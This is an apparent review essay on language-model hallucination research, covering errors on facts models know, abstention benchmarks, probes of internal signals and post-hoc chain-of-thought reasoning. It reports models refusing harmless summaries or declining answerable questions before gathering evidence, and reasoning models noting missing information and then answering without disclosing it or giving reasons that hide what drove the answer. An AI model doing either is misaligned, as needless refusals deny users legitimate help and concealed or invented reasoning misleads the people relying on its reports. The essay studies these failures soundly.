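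The confident errors tend to recur. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the sets of high-probability errors under the two openings overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for equally large random selections of errors. But the least confident errors also overlapped, by 18%, so a large part of this recurrence has little to do with high confidence.

Some of the confident errors may be correct answers. In one of the paper's six printed examples, Gemma answers "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues count this as wrong because the expected answer is "biodiversity", but ecologists use "species richness" for exactly that measure. In another, Gemma's chat version names Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, where the expected answer is June Lockhart. Lockhart played the part in the original series and Parker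 in the 2018 remake. The researchers had already filtered out synonyms and near matches, which removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, but a filter based on wording can't catch a different answer that is also correct. Other examples are plainly wrong, as when Mistral's chat version named J.K. Rowling as the *publisher* of a Harry Potter book with a probability of 0.99.

### One right answer among many wordings

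Kim and colleagues accept much weaker evidence of knowledge, since the model only has to answer correctly once, under any equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting. We can call an error *recoverable* if the model passes this test (their "semantic illusion"), and *persistent* if the model never gives the right answer or expresses doubt (their "confabulation").

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with up to 30 paraphrases of each question. Three of the instructions were only to give a short answer, and a fourth let the model say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table sorts the questions that a model first got wrong.

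| Instructions used for labelling | Recoverable | Persistent | Never right, but doubt expressed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that demand an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that invites "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The labelling rules guarantee part of this pattern, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that permission to decline removes errors from ignorance and leaves errors despite knowledge untouched. A question stays recoverable once the model has answered it correctly under any condition, no matter how often it says "I don't know" under the others, so adding an instruction could never reduce the 62%. A single "I don't know" also moves a question out of the persistent group, even if the model gave a wrong answer every other time. The table shows that the models said "I don't know" at least once to most of the questions they never got right, but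 not how often they would decline in practice.

Luck is another problem. If a model has a chance $p$ of guessing correctly on each of $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one hit is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the chance $p$ of a hit on each attempt is 1%, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one hit. Ten wordings, each tried with three instructions and five sampling settings, make 150 attempts and raise that chance to 78%. The true figure is lower because real attempts are far from independent, as a model often repeats itself. But even a model that knows nothing about a topic will sometimes pass this test.

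Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases weren't giving the answer away. Rewording a question barely changed the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, for either recoverable or persistent errors. On a typical recoverable question, Llama answered correctly for about 13% of the wordings and Gemma for about 17%. A model is unlikely to get an obscure name right that often by luck, but it could plausibly guess which ocean contains a certain trench. Few of these facts would count as known by *HACK*'s standard, which requires six correct answers out of six. Kim and colleagues also chose their questions to cover all their categories, so the 62% figure doesn't show how common recoverable errors are in ordinary use.

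### Knowing both facts and choosing wrongly

More capable models also get things wrong that they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested commercial models on a benchmark called TrapQA. Each of its 2,925 scientist questions asks the model to choose between two similar scientists, given a short biography that fits both and one fact that rules out one of them. In a simplified example from the paper, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description is of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. A model that has learned to link relativity with Einstein may choose him anyway.

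The researchers also asked two separate questions about the decisive fact, one for each scientist. If the model answered both correctly, they counted it as knowing what it needed.

| Model and level of thinking | Wrong when both facts known | Wrong otherwise | Share of errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 19.0% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
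| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.0% | 19.1% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 7.9% | 34.5% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53.0% |

Every model was less likely to choose wrongly when it knew both facts. But in six of the eight rows, the model knew both facts in more than half of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low thinking knew both facts for 76% of the questions, so those questions produced most of its errors even though its error rate on them was lower. This share can be high because a model knows a lot. It was highest for Gemini, which knew both facts for about 97% of the questions and made the fewest errors overall.

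The models could compare the scientists when the prompt included both profiles. They made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The difficulty was in recalling the decisive fact and applying it while choosing.

The paper explains the errors as shortcuts learned from training data. In its model of the process, each answer depends on an association, and $\pi$ is how common that association is in the training text. Simplified, its theorem is

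$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi(\text{shortcut association})}{\pi(\text{right association})}$$

If the shortcut association is common enough, the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one, despite the evidence in the prompt. But the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the two associations, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The researchers also could not measure $\pi$, because the companies don't release their training data.

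The models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so they weren't simply picking the more famous name. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61% of the questions. Claude at low thinking chose wrongly on 17% of those questions and 34% of the others. For GPT-5.2 at high thinking, the figures were 8% and 14%. Every model also erred less often when at least one of the two scientists was in the top 1% for fame. The researchers suggest that a more specific link, such as one between a person and an award or institution, misleads the model.

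TrapQA also includes 500 questions about everyday choices in which the prompt contains the information needed to answer correctly. In a similar example that inspired them, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there too. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These errors are failures of judgement rather than invented facts, but the models still answered wrongly when they had the necessary information.

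The researchers built the benchmark to trap models by pairing scientists with very similar profiles, and the models had to choose one of the two. The shares in the table therefore don't apply to ordinary errors, and they don't show whether a model would have declined to answer if allowed. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have affected its results.

### Facts that models have stored but can't recall

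*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact (an empty shelf) or because it stored the fact but can't retrieve it (a lost key).

The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact, typically about 100 words, and having it complete the sentence or answer a question about what came next. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the eight replies to either task were right. For the fact to count as *known*, the model had to answer four questions without the passage, getting each right more than half the time. Two asked for the fact in the order Wikipedia gives it, such as where the band Oasis played its first show, and two asked in reverse, such as which band played its first show at the Boardwalk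 club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But the leading models failed the knowledge test on 26% to 34% of the facts when they couldn't think before answering, and still failed on 11% to 12% when they could. More than 70% of the facts GPT-5.2 failed on were ones it had stored but couldn't recall.

The leading models had stored most of the rare facts as well. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It could directly recall 63% of the rare facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones. At least for facts on Wikipedia, a leading model's extra mistakes about obscure subjects may therefore come more from trouble recalling facts than from not having stored them.

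Models also had trouble with reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when questions followed the original order and 74% when they reversed it. With multiple-choice options, the models did at least about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, so they could recognise answers they couldn't produce.

Thinking before answering let leading models correctly give 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This supports the distinction between failing to recall a fact and failing to store it, although a 100-word passage might also help a model infer a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to rule this out by choosing facts that were hard to guess.

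They found no significant difference between questions that followed Wikipedia's wording and questions in more natural language. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that rewording often turned a wrong answer into a right one, because rewording can change the answers to many individual questions without making one style of question better on average. *HACK* found the same pattern with its openings, which had similar error rates but caused errors on different questions.

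The results so far give very different shares of errors despite knowledge:

| Test | Evidence that the model has the fact | Share of errors or failures |
|---|---|---|
| *HACK*, Llama-3.1-8B | Six right answers out of six | about 5% to 10% |
| Kim and colleagues, two small models | One right answer under any condition | 62% to 64% |
| *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, four commercial models | Right answers to two separate questions | 36% to 80% |
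| Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Recalling the fact when given its original context | over 70% |

*HACK* and the study by Kim and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B or models of a similar size, so the difference between 10% and 62% mostly reflects the evidence they required and the questions they chose. Model size also matters. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters but only 23% at 27 billion. As models store more, a larger share of their failures must involve facts they have stored, so one in ten is probably too low for today's leading models on facts of this kind. But no study in the table has applied *HACK*'s strict test to a leading model with ordinary questions and the option to decline.

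### Knowledge that never appears in an answer

A model's activations can contain information about a fact that the model never states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this for three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who made a product, which label a musician recorded for and who wrote a book. Each model produced 1,000 answers to every question, and the researchers added the correct answer by hand if it wasn't among them.

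They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ and a way $S$ of scoring answers,

$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs in which } S(\text{right answer}) > S(\text{wrong answer})}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

A value of 1 means every right answer scores above every wrong one. The researchers compared two kinds of score. *External* scores used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability of writing the answer and P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct. The *internal* score came from a probe that read the model's activations while the model processed the question and an answer.

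For all three models, the internal score showed more knowledge than any external score, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Under the definitions used here, such a fact counts as missing because no tested prompt brings it out, though the model still contains some trace of it.

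Using the probe to choose among a model's sampled answers raised accuracy by 12% in relative terms. A further 40% relative gain was out of reach because the model never produced the right answer for the probe to choose. Gekhman and colleagues credit Orgad and colleagues with earlier evidence that classifiers that use a model's internal states can improve its accuracy by choosing among its answers.

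The hand-added answers leave some doubt about this result. When a model never produced the correct answer, the added answer was the only candidate the model hadn't generated, and the probe might have detected that difference instead of the answer's truth. The result also seems to conflict with Lu's finding that correctness probes mostly track the model's own assessment of its answers, since here the probe outperformed P(True), which measures that assessment directly. The two findings can both hold, because Lu looked only at cases where the model's assessment was confident but wrong, while Gekhman and colleagues averaged over all kinds of cases.

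### Which of these errors can detectors catch?

If models showed clear signs of doubt when they got wrong something they knew, a detector could flag the error and the model could try again or decline to answer. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, none of which had access to the paraphrases used to label the errors. When the labels came only from instructions that demanded an answer, detectors based on uncertainty missed 36% of recoverable errors and 34% of persistent ones. When the labels also drew on the instruction that invited "I don't know", the detectors still missed 36% of recoverable errors but missed 50% of the few that remained persistent. Results varied so widely between methods that small differences mean little.

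Different methods suited different errors. Methods that check the model's wording for doubt were best at flagging answers that already expressed uncertainty and worst at flagging persistent errors. Methods that read internal activations detected persistent errors better than recoverable ones. Methods that compare repeated answers were the best of the uncertainty-based methods at *correcting* recoverable errors, presumably because the repeats sometimes included the right answer.

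On TrapQA's scientist questions, semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers, was barely better than chance at separating right choices from wrong ones when Llama-3.1-8B's chat version knew both facts (AUROC 0.52). Three detectors that use the model's activations scored between 0.57 and 0.73. A checker given both scientists' full profiles reached 0.93, but those profiles contained the information needed to work out the answer.

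The confident errors in *HACK* were also hard to catch. Methods that decline to answer when the model's certainty is low did well on hallucinations overall but much worse on confident errors about known facts. Instructing the model to reflect on its answer did worst. A probe trained on extra examples of these errors did best but still missed some. In the published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues also report that existing methods work less well on such errors than on hallucinations in general.

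## What do models do with questions that have no answer?

The last section covered errors on questions that have a right answer. Other questions have none, so a model can't succeed by recalling more. It has to decline, ask for more information or point out what is wrong with the question. Since any answer is wrong, the rate of wrong answers per question asked and invention among failures both equal the share of questions the model answers.

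### Kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Meta, is the broadest test of such questions. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. The table gives an example of each main kind of question and how often the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B abstained. The benchmark scores questions that science hasn't settled and questions about the future together.

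| Kind | Example | Llama 3.1 8B abstained |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |
| Information missing from the background text | A counsellor is advising Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? | 69% |
| Information missing from the question | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | 82% |
| Unknown to science | What is dark matter made of? | 79% (with future events) |
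| Future event | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% (with unknown to science) |
| Subjective matter | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | 73% |

This model had the most trouble with questions based on false premises. Another model, OLMo 7B, replied that Orwell began *Tom Sawyer* in 1938 and finished it in 1939, although Mark Twain published it in 1876. A firm answer to the question about inventors is a different mistake, because it presents an opinion as a fact but doesn't necessarily contain anything false.

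*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that categories like these describe the question and don't change from one model to another. Whether a fact is missing does depend on the model. AbstentionBench also includes "stale" questions, such as one about a television series' current audience score. Anyone can look that up, so the question has an answer that the model is missing. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 95% of the stale questions.

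### AbstentionBench and training for reasoning

Kirichenko and colleagues defined abstention broadly to cover "I don't know", a request for details, a correction of the premise and an answer with a clear caveat. A language model judged the replies, and its verdicts matched human labels 88% of the time.

The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. The best on average, Qwen2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have, and GPT-4o on 69%. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. Results varied far more by dataset, from near-perfect on a set of unknowable questions to near zero on medical questions with all patient information removed. On most datasets, models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

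The most surprising result was that two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, abstained less often than the ordinary chat models they were made from. The drop averaged 24 percentage points, even though accuracy on answerable questions rose. The table also includes two models from the Tülu 3 family, before and after a final stage of training that rewards answers a program can check.

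| Model and further training | Abstention before | Abstention after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, made into DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% | 46% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, made into s1.1 | 71% | 43% | 75% | 80% |
| Tülu 3 70B, rewarded for checkable answers | 67% | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Tülu 3 8B, rewarded for checkable answers | 53% | 51% | 74% | 75% |

The evidence for a large drop therefore comes from two models, and Tülu's drop was only one or two points. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained on 66% of the questions, about as often as the better chat models. These results show that training for reasoning can make abstention worse, but not that it always does.

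A larger reasoning budget made s1.1 more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining, and on one set of maths problems it abstained less. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite, confident answers. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing, because training on problems with checkable answers gives no credit for noticing that a problem has no answer. A system prompt that described the kinds of faulty question raised abstention in both chat and reasoning models, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a change in training also improved abstention.

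### Newer models

Some models from 2026 do much better when the test lets them abstain. In *EarthRecord* (2026), AI agents use four decades of satellite images to answer questions about changes in land use. They can always reply "insufficient evidence", which is the correct reply to 12 of the questions. Each model tried those 12 questions three times, for 36 runs in total. Ten models gave the correct reply in at least 30 runs, but Kimi K2.5 did so in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5.

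Several of OpenAI's models also declined many questions that they should have answered. On 41 questions about recognising something that requires a map, the reported percentages work out as follows:

| Runs on 41 answerable questions | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 88 |
| Wrong | 1 | 25 |
| Declined | 72 | 10 |

GPT-6 Astra gave almost no wrong answers, but it got far fewer right than GPT-6 Sol. Across all the recognition questions, GPT-6 Astra declined 25 in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. When GPT-6 Astra and two similar models declined, they had usually made only two or three tool calls, usually without looking at an image, compared with five to ten calls when they answered. Many of these refusals came before the model had gathered the evidence it needed, so a high abstention score doesn't by itself show that a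 model can tell which questions have answers.

*EarthRecord* has only 12 questions of this kind, and it explicitly gives models the option to decline. People usually don't mention that option when they ask a chatbot about something that never happened.

### False premises and a model on people's devices

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the language model that Apple builds into its devices and lets app developers use. It has about three billion parameters and runs on the device, typically with no larger model to check its output. The researchers asked it 150 answerable questions and 110 with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist. They used a fixed set of rules to mark a reply as an abstention if it declined to answer or challenged the premise.

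The model invented an answer to 69.1% of the false-premise questions. It wrongly declined only 0.7% of the answerable ones, which is a single question. Three other small models invented answers much less often:

| Model | Invented answers to false-premise questions |
|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% |
| Ministral-3B | 7.3% |

These are rates per question asked. The other models ran on remote servers with different settings, which may account for part of the gap, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Small size can't fully explain it either, since all four models have between three and four billion parameters. Pandey and colleagues didn't record which version of Apple's model they tested, so the figures may not hold for later versions.

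Apple's model refused to summarise 18.4% of 310 harmless texts, while the other three models refused none. A more permissive setting that Apple provides made no difference. Apple's model was therefore not simply reluctant to decline. One general threshold for caution can't easily explain both its inventions and its refusals, since lowering the threshold would lead to more inventions and raising it would lead to more needless refusals.

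Pandey and colleagues counted the model as confident when it rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100, and it did so for every answer it invented. But its ratings on ordinary factual questions averaged 98.8 and separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.47). Almost any answer from this model, true or false, would count as confident, so its ratings can't show whether it invents answers more often when it is confident.

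The researchers took five answers to each question and had the system abstain when the answers disagreed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, confident inventions fell from 75% to 2.6%. The model had given near-maximum ratings even to answers that it did not repeat consistently. Part of the improvement came from abstaining far more often in general, because under the same rule the system answered only 28% of ordinary factual questions. On 103 such questions, the number of right answers fell from about 44 to 24. Disagreement between answers was therefore a warning sign, but it also appeared on many questions that the model could answer.

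*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question was worded to presuppose them more strongly.

### Questions with the subject removed

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on two versions of the same 142 factual questions. One version was complete, and the other left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers.

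| Pooled results for five models | Complete question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for details or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong answers among answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 96% | 51% |

The last row follows from Sadi and colleagues' figures. Whether removing the subject made errors more or less common depends on how they are counted. A larger share of the models' answers were wrong, but the models answered fewer questions, so wrong answers per question asked fell slightly. The share of failures that were invented answers fell by almost half, because the models now often asked which chief the user meant, though they still gave an answer in two-thirds of cases.

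Some of those answers were right, even though the questions were supposed to be unanswerable. Some shortened questions still narrowed the answer down a good deal. Many came from public quiz collections, so a model may have seen the full version in training and filled in the missing name. Other right answers may have been lucky guesses.

The models rarely warned the user that they were guessing. Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions, or 5.7%, named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. A hedge such as "I think" appeared in 27% of wrong answers to shortened questions and 22% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Sadi and colleagues didn't measure internal signs of doubt.

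The researchers prompted the models for an accurate and concise answer without inviting questions, and they turned off or minimised the models' reasoning. Either choice could have affected how often the models asked for details. Fourteen of the 142 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the researchers hadn't included, so even their complete versions lacked information. Without those questions, the error rate among answers given still rose, from 34.1% to 48.8%.

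Two raters agreed closely when scoring the replies, but both marked many requests for details as wrong answers. A later check reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, including 238 replies to shortened questions. Under the original labels, the models would have seemed to give about twice as many wrong answers to the shortened questions.

### Looking for "unanswerable" inside the model

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have no internal sign that the question is unanswerable, or it may have one and answer anyway. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) looked for such a sign. They gave two models a passage and a question, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. In one example, the passage mentions what came before Early Gothic architecture, but the question is about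 what came after it.

The researchers built their probe much as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did, but used the difference between average activations on unanswerable and answerable questions. They computed this difference at every layer and at several positions just after the question, then kept the direction that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable" when added to the activations. When the direction came from the same collection of questions it was tested on, the probe caught 84% of unanswerable questions in Llama-3-8B and 82% in Gemma-3-12B. When it came from a different collection, the share caught fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for an ordinary trained classifier.

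Adding the direction at high strength made the models decline about 97% of the unanswerable questions, but also 95% of the answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced those figures to 19% and 2%. The direction can therefore control whether a model declines, as expected, since Lavi and colleagues selected it for that effect. But it may represent a readiness to decline for any reason, rather than a judgement about the question.

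*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) supports that doubt. The researchers derived a similar direction from question-answering tests. Adding it raised abstention on subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions from 44% or less to between 88% and 98%. But it also raised abstention on friendly small talk from 8–14% to 64–90%. In reply to "Hey man, what's up?", Llama began explaining that there was no earlier conversation. Small talk is answerable in the ordinary sense, so this direction seems to produce a general reluctance to respond.

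### Answerability or wording?

A probe can also succeed by detecting how unanswerable questions are worded. Researchers often take answerable questions from quizzes and unanswerable ones from philosophy or speculation, so the two are worded differently. A probe that separates them may be detecting that a question is odd or implausible rather than that it has no answer.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this objection on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from SelfAware, a benchmark with the problem just described, and CREPE, a collection of questions that people had posted on a Reddit forum. About a quarter of the CREPE questions rest on a false premise. Wagner also trained a simple classifier on the words of the questions, without using a language model. The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating faulty questions from sound ones.

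| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Model asked whether it can answer | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Much of the probe's near-perfect performance on SelfAware comes from wording, since a classifier that uses only the words scores 0.87. On CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same people and sound alike, the words are much less informative and the probe's score drops sharply. It still beats the word-based classifier, and a simpler probe, built like Lavi and colleagues' direction from the difference between average activations, scores 0.74 to 0.78. A probe trained on SelfAware also works moderately well on CREPE, scoring 0.65 to 0.70. Wording therefore probably doesn't explain all of the probes' apparent success,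 though a more capable text classifier might close more of the gap, because Wagner's used only which words appeared.

Lavi and colleagues' direction also did worst on false premises. After they adjusted the threshold, its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 71% to 79% on SelfAware and 59% to 62% on CREPE, which tests false premises. A question with a false premise can look normal, and spotting the error requires knowledge of the subject.

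Researchers can reduce the problem by leaving the question unchanged. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does this in a multiple-choice test of Arctic science. It replaces the correct option with another wrong one, so the model should abstain. A probe trained on the original and altered versions could not rely on the wording of the question, although it might still rely on differences in the options.

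### Does a model that answers take the question to be answerable?

Models mostly seem to think they can answer questions with ordinary-sounding false premises. When Wagner asked Qwen2.5-7B directly whether a question was sound, it gave an average score of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to those with false premises. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B openly challenged none of 120 false premises. These results fit the view that models make things up when a can-answer signal is on, since the models accepted the premise and then answered as usual. But the models' confidence was about the same for sound and faulty questions, so the results don't show that models are more confident in invented answers than in others, and they give little support to Mason and Anand's claim that models are most confident when they fabricate.

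Wagner then told Llama to point out any false assumption in a question instead of answering it. Llama challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound ones, claiming in one case that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. The instruction made both models object more often, but it did not make them much better at distinguishing false premises from sound ones.

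The probe could help with that choice. When Wagner gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspect, Llama challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. When he gave it for a random 35%, Llama challenged 26% of false premises and 20% of sound ones. The activations therefore contained some usable information about false premises that didn't affect Llama's ordinary answers. But the probe often misjudged questions, so calling this information an "off" signal would be too strong.

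The SelfAware results are harder to reconcile with misplaced confidence. Wagner's models were about as unsure of their answers to unanswerable questions as they were of their wrong answers to answerable ones, and clearly less sure of both than of their right answers. The AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67 don't show this, because the models got 58% to 72% of the answerable questions wrong, so low confidence was common in both groups. If the can-answer signal is confidence in the answer, the models tended to invent answers to unanswerable questions when that signal was weak.

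Reasoning models provide stronger evidence against the view, because their written reasoning sometimes identifies what is wrong with the question. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' examples, s1.1 was asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, but the question omitted both the ladder's length and the speed of its base. The model noted that the length was missing, tried several possible lengths, and eventually chose one of the four options without mentioning the missing information. The researchers found many more expressions of doubt when they evaluated the reasoning along with the final answers than when they evaluated the final answers alone.

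In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems that others had made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key fact or leaving a symbol undefined. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. In the main tests, they did so for only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. Otherwise they either invented what was missing, such as a handling charge that the problem never mentioned, or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit. A model that never finishes hasn't made up an answer, so the remaining 46% to 83% overstates how often the models invented one.

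The researchers interrupted the models' reasoning at intervals and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model ran out of space, it had replied "I don't know" at least once. It had also done so in a notable share of the cases where it later invented an answer. The researchers then asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many gave the correct reason. This second test is weaker evidence, because the request itself reveals that something is wrong.

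Probes on the activations became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most classified over 80% of problems correctly. But the models had less confidence in "I don't know" when they failed to abstain than when they succeeded. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the fault but lack the confidence to act on it. Their title's claim that the models "err knowingly" goes further than the evidence, because a model that says "I don't know" at one point may reach a different result a few steps later.

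Even so, the model produced some of these inventions after it had identified the fault, which we wouldn't expect if inventions need a can-answer signal. Defenders of that view could reply that a second signal favouring an answer was also present and outweighed the doubt. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in chat models, where a late push towards abstaining was often too weak to prevent an answer. To test that reply without making it true by definition, researchers would have to measure the signal favouring an answer separately from the model's decision to answer, then compare how often it is active for faulty questions the model answers and for those it declines.

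## Do models invent reasons more when the answer is already settled?

Some of the reasoning models in the last section wrote that a problem lacked information, then chose an answer and didn't mention this in their final reply. Models can make up reasons as well as facts. If misplaced confidence is the cause, models should invent reasons mostly when they have already settled on an answer and only have to defend it.

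Researchers use the word "unfaithful" for several different things, which should be counted separately. Suppose someone asks a model whether a whale is a fish, and it replies that whales breathe air and nurse their young, so they are mammals. The model may have settled on "no" before it wrote anything. Or it may have been inclined to say "yes" until it read in the prompt that a professor thinks the answer is no. Then the reply leaves out what changed the model's answer, although every sentence in it is true. If the reply had claimed that whales have no backbone, it would contain a false step, whether or not the model had settled on its answer beforehand.

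Settling on an answer early is not a fault in itself, but it becomes a problem when the answer is wrong. A mathematician who has known a theorem for years can still write out a valid proof of it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, argue that settling early can even be efficient. Re-deriving an answer the model already has right wastes computation, and a model that makes a mistake partway through its reasoning may do better to return to its original answer than to continue from the mistake.

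### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues asked five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the final colon. Their probe was the difference between the average activations before a "yes" answer and before a "no" answer.

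The probe predicted the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct, with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It scored 0.99 to 1.00 on anachronisms and social judgements, 0.81 to 0.96 on sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Written reasoning also tended to help most on logic, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, so the models probably worked out many of those answers while writing.

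The researchers also tested whether answers that could be predicted before the reasoning still depended on it. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than a fifth of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the models mostly didn't need their reasoning to reach an answer. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed.

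The researchers then steered the models along the probe's direction while the models wrote. This often flipped correct answers to wrong ones, and it did so more often than equally strong steering in unrelated directions. One model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible.

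The written reasoning didn't always fit the new answer so neatly. GPT-5 mini classified the reasoning behind answers that steering had made wrong, and a random sample of 200 divides as follows:

| | Conclusion follows from the stated premises | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | 5 | 40 |
| **At least one premise false** | 47 | 108 |

Cox and colleagues use "confabulation" only for the 47 cases in which a false premise properly supports the wrong answer, as in the Messi example. In the 40 cases they call "non-entailment", the model stated true premises and then ignored them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. They call the remaining 108 "hallucination", where the reasoning was both false and incoherent. (The five apparently sound cases must be classification errors, since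 sound reasoning can't lead to a wrong answer.)

The conclusion followed from the reasoning in only about a quarter of the sample. Incoherent reasoning became more common as the steering grew stronger, which suggests that steering itself caused some of it. The researchers also steered the models during the final answer, so part of the effect may be a direct push towards "yes" or "no". The sample contains only answers that steering had made wrong, so it shows what a model may write to defend a wrong answer, but not how often settled answers come with false reasons in normal use.

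The results also carried over poorly to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The probe was much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped only slightly more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models settle most answers while writing.

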